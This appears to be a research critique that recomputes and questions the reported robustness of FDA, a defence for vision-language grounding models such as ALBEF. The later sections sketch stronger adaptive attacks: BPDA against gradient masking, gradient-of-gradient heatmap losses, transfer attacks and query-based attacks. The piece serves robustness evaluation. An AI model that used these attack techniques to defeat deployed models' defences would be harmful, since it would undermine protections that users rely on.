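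Bao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multimodal Large Language Models*, address the difficulties of grounding more directly. Their attacker is an image-editing model that adds distracting objects to a scene. In one example, a model correctly judges where a phone lies relative to a bottle, but fails once the attacker adds a canister nearby. The attacker receives a full reward only if the regions around the objects in the question stay nearly the same and the MLLM answers wrongly twice in a row. The MLLM then trains on edited images for which its previous version answered correctly in three to seven out of ten attempts, which excludes cases that are too easy or too hard, and the cycle repeats.

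The edits can change everything outside the protected regions, so no pixel budget applies. The training rewards correct answers instead of accurate boxes. The objects in the question do not move, so their original boxes would remain valid, and Acc@0.5 would be easy to compute before and after the edits.

Most figures on localisation by MLLMs with a defence in place come from papers that present attacks, such as Ran and Zhao's on screenshots and Li and colleagues' on backdoors. Neither group trained a model to resist altered pixels.

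## Recomputing the defence results

Tian and colleagues report that FDA reduces the success rate of targeted attacks on grounding by 93.16% at a budget of 2/255 and by 91.50% at 4/255. *Pay Less Attention to Function Words for Free Robustness of Vision-Language Models* describes FDA's result as an almost complete defence. The paper doesn't show the working behind these percentages, but its appendix gives enough detail to recalculate them. The intermediate figures here come from that recalculation.

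The recalculation roughly confirms the percentages, but the effect they measure is small. The attacks made undefended ALBEF choose the attacker's box in about seven more cases per hundred, and FDA reduced that increase to less than one per hundred. Several signs also suggest that the attacks were much weaker than they could have been.

### What counts as a successful targeted attack

The target is the box of another object in the same image, or a box in the top left corner if the image has only one annotated object.

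Under APGD at 2/255, undefended ALBEF hit the target for 20.40% of the expressions on test A, where the objects are people. It already hit the target for 10.40% without any attack, because it sometimes confuses one object with another. The attack therefore accounts for 10.00 points. Tian and colleagues report a success rate of 11.16%, which fits the formula

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{H' - H}{1 - H} = \frac{0.2040 - 0.1040}{1 - 0.1040} = 0.1116,$$

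where $H'$ is the hit rate under attack and $H$ the hit rate without it. The denominator leaves out the expressions for which the model chose the target box anyway. The paper doesn't state this formula, but it reproduces most of the printed success rates.

With FDA, the hit rate was 11.47% without the attack and 13.60% with it. Dividing the 2.13-point difference by 88.53% gives a success rate of 2.41%, which is 78% lower than the 11.16% without FDA. The raw hit rate fell by only a third, from 20.40% to 13.60%, because most of the remaining hits are mistakes the model makes even without an attack.

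The table gives the hit rates in per cent. "Masked" is masked APGD, the adaptive attack.

| Budget | Defence | Test A: no attack | PGD | APGD | Masked | Test B: no attack | PGD | APGD | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | None | 10.40 | 16.40 | 20.40 | 20.40 | 20.93 | 25.73 | 26.53 | 27.30 |
| 2/255 | TeCoA | 11.87 | 17.87 | 18.67 | 18.93 | 21.33 | 24.00 | 26.27 | 26.13 |
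| 2/255 | FARE | 13.07 | 18.40 | 22.13 | 22.00 | 20.67 | 24.27 | 26.00 | 25.87 |
| 2/255 | FDA | 11.47 | 12.67 | 13.60 | 13.06 | 20.40 | 20.26 | 19.87 | 20.13 |
| 4/255 | None | 10.40 | 17.47 | 20.40 | 20.40 | 20.93 | 24.40 | 26.53 | 27.30 |
| 4/255 | TeCoA | 11.87 | 18.00 | 19.07 | 19.33 | 21.33 | 24.13 | 26.13 | 26.13 |
| 4/255 | FARE | 13.07 | 18.93 | 21.47 | 22.00 | 20.67 | 24.27 | 26.27 | 25.87 |
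| 4/255 | FDA | 11.47 | 12.80 | 13.33 | 13.33 | 20.40 | 20.67 | 19.87 | 20.13 |

At 2/255, the average excess across the three attacks and two splits is 7.1 points with no defence, 5.4 with TeCoA, 6.2 with FARE and 0.7 with FDA. The figures at 4/255 are almost the same. FDA clearly did better than the other two defences in this test.

Eight of the 48 success rates in the paper's main results differ from those its appendix implies, by up to one percentage point. For attacks with no defence in place, the appendix also repeats the same APGD and masked APGD figures for both budgets, probably by mistake. None of these discrepancies changes the ranking of the defences.

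### How six reductions average 93.16%

Tian and colleagues calculated a separate reduction for each attack and split, then took the mean. The table shows the six values at 2/255, in per cent.

| Split and attack | Success rate, no defence | Success rate, FDA | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test A, PGD | 6.70 | 1.36 | 79.8 |
| Test A, APGD | 11.16 | 2.41 | 78.4 |
| Test A, masked APGD | 11.16 | 1.80 | 83.9 |
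| Test B, PGD | 6.07 | −0.18 | 102.9 |
| Test B, APGD | 7.08 | −0.67 | 109.4 |
| Test B, masked APGD | 7.42 | −0.34 | 104.6 |

On test B, the model with FDA chose the target box slightly less often under attack than when it was not attacked, so the attack's success rates were negative. The main results print these rates as 0.00, but the average reduction of 93.16% can be reproduced only with the negative values. These values produce three reductions of more than 100%, although 100% already means that the attack had no effect. Capping them at 100% lowers the mean to 90.4%. At 4/255, where two reductions exceed 100%, the same cap lowers the mean from 91.50% to 89.4%.

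"About 90%" is therefore a fair summary of the average, but the splits differ. FDA removed about four fifths of the attack's effect on the people split and all of the smaller effect on the split with other objects.

The attack's success rate on the undefended model may be low partly because the detector often proposes no suitable box, especially when the target is an arbitrary box in the top left corner. Tian and colleagues do not report the share of expressions with a reachable target, which is the highest success rate an ideal attack could achieve. If that share were 50%, for example, an attack that hit the target 20% of the time would succeed in 40% of the possible cases.

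### Untargeted attacks

For untargeted attacks, Tian and colleagues calculate "attack success rate" in two other ways. The appendix gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points, while the main results divide that loss by clean accuracy and average the result over the two test splits. PGD at 2/255 lowered undefended ALBEF's accuracy from 65.9% to 48.5% on test A and from 46.3% to 33.1% on test B. The appendix therefore gives success rates of 17.4 and 13.2, and the main results give 27.46%, the mean of 26.4% and 28.5%.

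Both calculations let newly correct answers offset lost ones. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which compares attacks and defences on image classifiers, counts only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack.

The next table gives percentage accuracy under untargeted attack. For these tests, Tian and colleagues used FDA only in combination with TeCoA or FARE, and applied it to all fusion layers instead of just the first two.

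| Budget | Defence | Test A: PGD | APGD | Masked | Test B: PGD | APGD | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | None | 48.5 | 50.0 | 50.6 | 33.1 | 38.9 | 38.7 |
| 2/255 | TeCoA | 56.5 | 54.9 | 54.9 | 42.0 | 40.4 | 40.3 |
| 2/255 | TeCoA with FDA | 56.6 | 55.1 | 55.2 | 41.7 | 40.5 | 40.3 |
| 2/255 | FARE | 54.8 | 52.4 | 52.2 | 41.8 | 40.0 | 40.1 |
| 2/255 | FARE with FDA | 54.5 | 53.1 | 53.2 | 41.0 | 40.4 | 40.3 |
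| 4/255 | None | 44.5 | 47.2 | 47.7 | 31.4 | 37.7 | 37.5 |
| 4/255 | TeCoA | 56.4 | 52.2 | 52.5 | 42.1 | 39.1 | 38.7 |
| 4/255 | TeCoA with FDA | 57.0 | 53.6 | 53.3 | 41.9 | 39.4 | 39.2 |
| 4/255 | FARE | 54.8 | 52.4 | 50.6 | 41.6 | 39.1 | 39.0 |
| 4/255 | FARE with FDA | 54.5 | 53.1 | 51.8 | 41.7 | 39.3 | 39.1 |

TeCoA and FARE do much better against these attacks than against the targeted ones. If we take the most harmful attack in each row, TeCoA raised accuracy at 4/255 from 44.5% to 52.2% on test A and from 31.4% to 38.7% on test B. This supports the suspicion that the targeted comparison favoured FDA.

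FDA added very little. According to the paper, it improved the average reduction in attack success from 39.68% to 40.30% with TeCoA and from 34.69% to 39.35% with FARE. These averages do not follow from the paper's success rates. A plain mean over the three attacks and two budgets gives 44.6% for TeCoA alone and 45.0% with FDA, and 39.9% for FARE alone and 44.1% with FDA. The TeCoA calculation corrects one success rate, which the main results print as 12.01 instead of 12.99.

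The improvement of about 4 points with FARE also overstates the benefit of FDA. Averaged over all attacks, splits and budgets, FDA raised accuracy under attack by only 0.3 points with either TeCoA or FARE. The model with FARE and FDA had a lower clean accuracy on test A (63.7% instead of 64.2%), which accounts for part of its smaller loss. Even if the tests used every expression in test A, an accuracy near 53% would have a standard error of about 0.7 points.

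The appendix contains errors here too. It gives the same APGD figures for FARE on test A at both budgets, both with and without FDA. The main results imply that the figures at 4/255 should be about 50.8% and 51.6%, not the 52.4% and 53.1% listed in the appendix. This does not affect the average gain of 0.3 points.

### Checks on the strength of the attacks

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) sets out ways to tell whether a model withstood an attack because it is robust or because the attack was weak. It followed a long series of defences that failed when other researchers attacked them more carefully.

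One check is that a larger budget must make an attack more successful. Any image within 2/255 of the original is also within 4/255, so an attacker with the larger budget could reuse it. The results in *DRIFT* (2025), which tests a defence for image classifiers, pass this check, with accuracy under PGD falling steadily from 76.13% at 2/255 to 58.62% at 20/255.

Several of Tian and colleagues' results fail this check. On test B, targeted PGD succeeded against undefended ALBEF for 25.73% of expressions at 2/255 but only 24.40% at 4/255. On test A, APGD's success rate against FDA fell from 13.60% to 13.33% at the larger budget. Under untargeted PGD, the model with TeCoA and FDA was more accurate at the larger budget on both splits. The differences are small, but a sound attack should do better with twice the budget. PGD may have taken too few steps, or its step size may have been wrong for the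 larger budget.

The ranking of PGD and APGD is also odd, because APGD usually does at least as well as plain PGD. In *SDM* (2026), APGD's success rate on image classifiers is about 0.6 points higher than PGD's. But against undefended ALBEF, untargeted APGD at 4/255 left 37.7% accuracy on test B, while PGD left 31.4%. APGD was also weaker than PGD in the untargeted retrieval tests without a defence. Against TeCoA and FARE on grounding, however, APGD did more harm than PGD.

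This suggests a problem with how at least one of the attacks was set up, so that attack's failure against a defended model is weak evidence of robustness. It doesn't necessarily mean the defences' benefit is exaggerated, because a stronger APGD would also have lowered the undefended model's accuracy, which could make the measured improvement larger.

Zheng and colleagues' Feature Guidance Attack, published in 2024, did more damage than Tian and colleagues' PGD with half the budget. It changed only the image, and at 2/255 it reduced undefended ALBEF's accuracy to 42.18% on test A and 29.33% on test B. PGD at 4/255 left 44.5% and 31.4%. The clean scores in the two papers agree to within rounding, so the results are reasonably comparable. Neither group tried the Feature Guidance Attack on a model with FDA.

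The attack's objective could also be the problem. Tian and colleagues say they follow the targeted settings of Gao and colleagues, who raised the probability that MiniGPT-v2 would write certain coordinates. ALBEF doesn't write coordinates, so the attack on it must have used a different loss, which the paper does not describe. The choice of loss can matter a lot, as the attacks on screenshots showed.

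The paper also omits the number of steps and random restarts. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps until the success rate stops rising, and trying several random starting points. They also recommend increasing the budget until accuracy falls to the level of random guessing. For ALBEF, random guessing means choosing at random among the detector's boxes. If accuracy stayed well above that level at a budget large enough to destroy the image, the attack would be faulty.

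### The masked attack

Tian and colleagues tried to design an adaptive attack, Masked APGD. It hides the function words during its search, so it has to mislead the model through the remaining words, such as "man" and "cap".

On retrieval, masking function words makes APGD much more effective even when there is no FDA to evade. At 4/255, ordinary APGD succeeded against undefended ALBEF in 16.1% of searches for an image, and masked APGD succeeded in 80.9%. Ordinary APGD therefore missed most of the harm that was possible within the same budget. The result also counts against the theory behind FDA, because hiding function words should have weakened the attack if they were the easiest way to mislead the model. They may instead waste the attacker's effort, since an image that fits "the" or "of" better is no closer to the target text than to any other.

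The next table gives success rates for the same task, in per cent. The last column gives the reduction that Tian and colleagues report, averaged over three attacks (PGD, APGD and masked APGD) and both directions of retrieval.

| Model | APGD: no defence | APGD: FDA | Masked: no defence | Masked: FDA | Reported reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | 16.1 | 13.7 | 80.9 | 75.8 | 14.7 |
| TCL | 81.1 | 58.6 | 81.6 | 86.2 | 13.6 |
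| BLIP | 86.4 | 28.4 | 71.3 | 60.6 | 56.4 |

If we take the more successful of the two attacks in each case, FDA lowered the success rate from 80.9% to 75.8% on ALBEF and from 86.4% to 60.6% on BLIP, but raised it from 81.6% to 86.2% on TCL. The reported averages are more favourable because they weight attacks that FDA stops and attacks that it doesn't equally. Carlini and colleagues recommend counting an input as broken if any of the attacks breaks it, but Tian and colleagues don't give results in that form.

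Masking changed the hit rate by less than one percentage point in every grounding comparison, probably because many RefCOCO+ expressions contain no function words to hide. For those expressions, masked APGD is the same attack as ordinary APGD. The grounding results therefore barely test FDA against an attack designed around it.

Tian and colleagues state that all their attacks had full access to FDA's extra operations. This is better than computing the images on an undefended model. But access to the defended model's gradients is not enough if they are uninformative, a problem that Carlini and colleagues call gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed that an attacker can often get round this problem with a different loss.

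Parts of FDA could cause such a problem, though there is no direct evidence that they do. At each position, FDA keeps the smaller of two results, so the gradient passes through only that one. An attack may then overlook the other result even when a slightly larger change would make it the smaller. FDA's gate, whose formula is unpublished, could also cause the problem. If it switches abruptly between two settings, its gradient would be zero almost everywhere. The attacker could use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which keeps the exact calculation when running the model and uses a smooth approximation only to compute the gradient.

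A stronger adaptive attack would also aim directly at the way ALBEF chooses a box. Its loss would reward heat in the target box and penalise heat in the correct one. ALBEF computes the heatmap from a gradient, so PGD would need the gradient of a gradient. This takes more computation, but standard software supports it.

An attacker could also exploit the subtraction itself by drawing the function words' attention to the correct object, which the defence would then suppress. A general attack might produce this effect without optimising for it directly, but a loss that explicitly rewards it would be a better test.

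Two other checks need fewer resources and don't depend on the defended model's gradients. One is to create adversarial images on undefended ALBEF and test them on the version with FDA. The two models have the same architecture and number of parameters, so many of the images should transfer. The other is to run an attack that only queries the model and estimates from its outputs which changes to the image help. If either succeeded more often than PGD or APGD, that would be strong evidence that the gradients were misleading.

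### How many expressions the tests used

Nearly all the targeted hit rates are multiples of 1/750, or 0.1333%. For example, 20.40% is 153 out of 750 and 13.60% is 102 out of 750. Only about one in thirteen rates would fit this pattern by chance. Tian and colleagues therefore probably attacked 750 expressions per split, although the full splits are more than six times as large. They don't mention using a sample.

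The missing code could settle this, and without it an independent attack is also much harder. Athalye and colleagues analysed defences from ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, and spent five times as long rebuilding them as testing their security.

If the sample was 750 expressions, the reductions of more than 100% on test B depend on very few of them. The model with FDA hit the target one fewer time under PGD, four fewer times under APGD and two fewer times under masked APGD than it did without an attack.

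On test A, APGD at 2/255 raised the number of hits by 75 on undefended ALBEF and by 16 on the model with FDA. The uncertainty in these increases depends on how many expressions changed from miss to hit and how many from hit to miss, which the paper does not report. If the attack removed no hits, the 2.13-point increase with FDA would have a standard error of 0.5 points. If the hits with and without the attack were unrelated, the standard error would be 1.7 points.

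| Assumption | Standard error of FDA's excess | Plausible reduction on test A under APGD |
|---|---|---|
| The attack only adds hits | 0.5 points | 68% to 89% |
| Hits with and without the attack are unrelated | 1.7 points | 44% to 100% |

These ranges extend two standard errors on either side of the measured excess. They don't include the uncertainty in the undefended model's excess, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger. It is larger still if the sample contains several expressions for the same object.

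We can be more confident that FDA differs from no defence than about the exact size of the difference. On test A, the difference is 7.9 points, with a standard error of 2.5 points even if the hits with and without the attack are unrelated. On test B, it is 6.1 points, with a standard error of up to 3.0. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the benefit on test A, but the evidence from test B is weaker. A sample of 750 expressions is far too small to justify reporting the reduction to two decimal places, as 93.16%.

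The sample size behind the untargeted results is harder to infer, because the paper rounds those accuracies to one decimal place.

### Settings compared on the test splits

Tian and colleagues scored the validation split without an attack but not under one. They compared FDA in the first layer, the first two layers and all layers on test A and test B. Their main result is the best version's score on those same test splits. The usual practice is to choose the settings on the validation split and use the test splits once.

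At 2/255, all three versions of the defence hit the attacker's target about equally often. The raw hit rates under attack average 17.4% with FDA in the first layer, 17.0% with all layers and 16.6% with the first two, compared with 22.8% for the undefended model. The reported reductions in attack success, which range from 71% to 92%, make the choice of layers look more important than these hit rates do.

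Their scores differ so much because the formula subtracts the hits that each version makes without an attack. Under APGD at 2/255 on test A, the version with FDA in all layers hit the target 97 times out of 750, compared with 76 times without an attack, an excess of 2.80 points. The chosen version, with FDA in two layers, hit the target 102 times under attack and 86 times without, an excess of 2.13 points. It therefore gets a better score despite hitting the target more often under attack, partly because it made more of these mistakes to begin with.

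The hit rates are similar, so FDA's benefit does not seem to depend on finding exactly the right layers. This similarity is also a reason to quote a range of about 70% to 90% instead of the highest figure. A cleaner test would choose the layers and attack settings on the validation split, then attack every expression in both test splits.

### What Tian and colleagues can claim

The results support a claim about one model, one dataset and one kind of attack. On RefCOCO+, fine-tuning ALBEF with FDA prevented most of the additional target hits caused by the tested PGD and APGD attacks at 2/255 and 4/255, with no measurable loss of clean accuracy. FDA prevented more of these hits than the lightly trained TeCoA and FARE did.

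The results also support the claim that adding FDA to TeCoA or FARE does no apparent harm. They do not show a useful gain from adding it, and they include no evidence on how FDA alone performs against untargeted attacks on grounding. The claim of "almost complete defence" would be justified only if the stronger attacks described above also failed.
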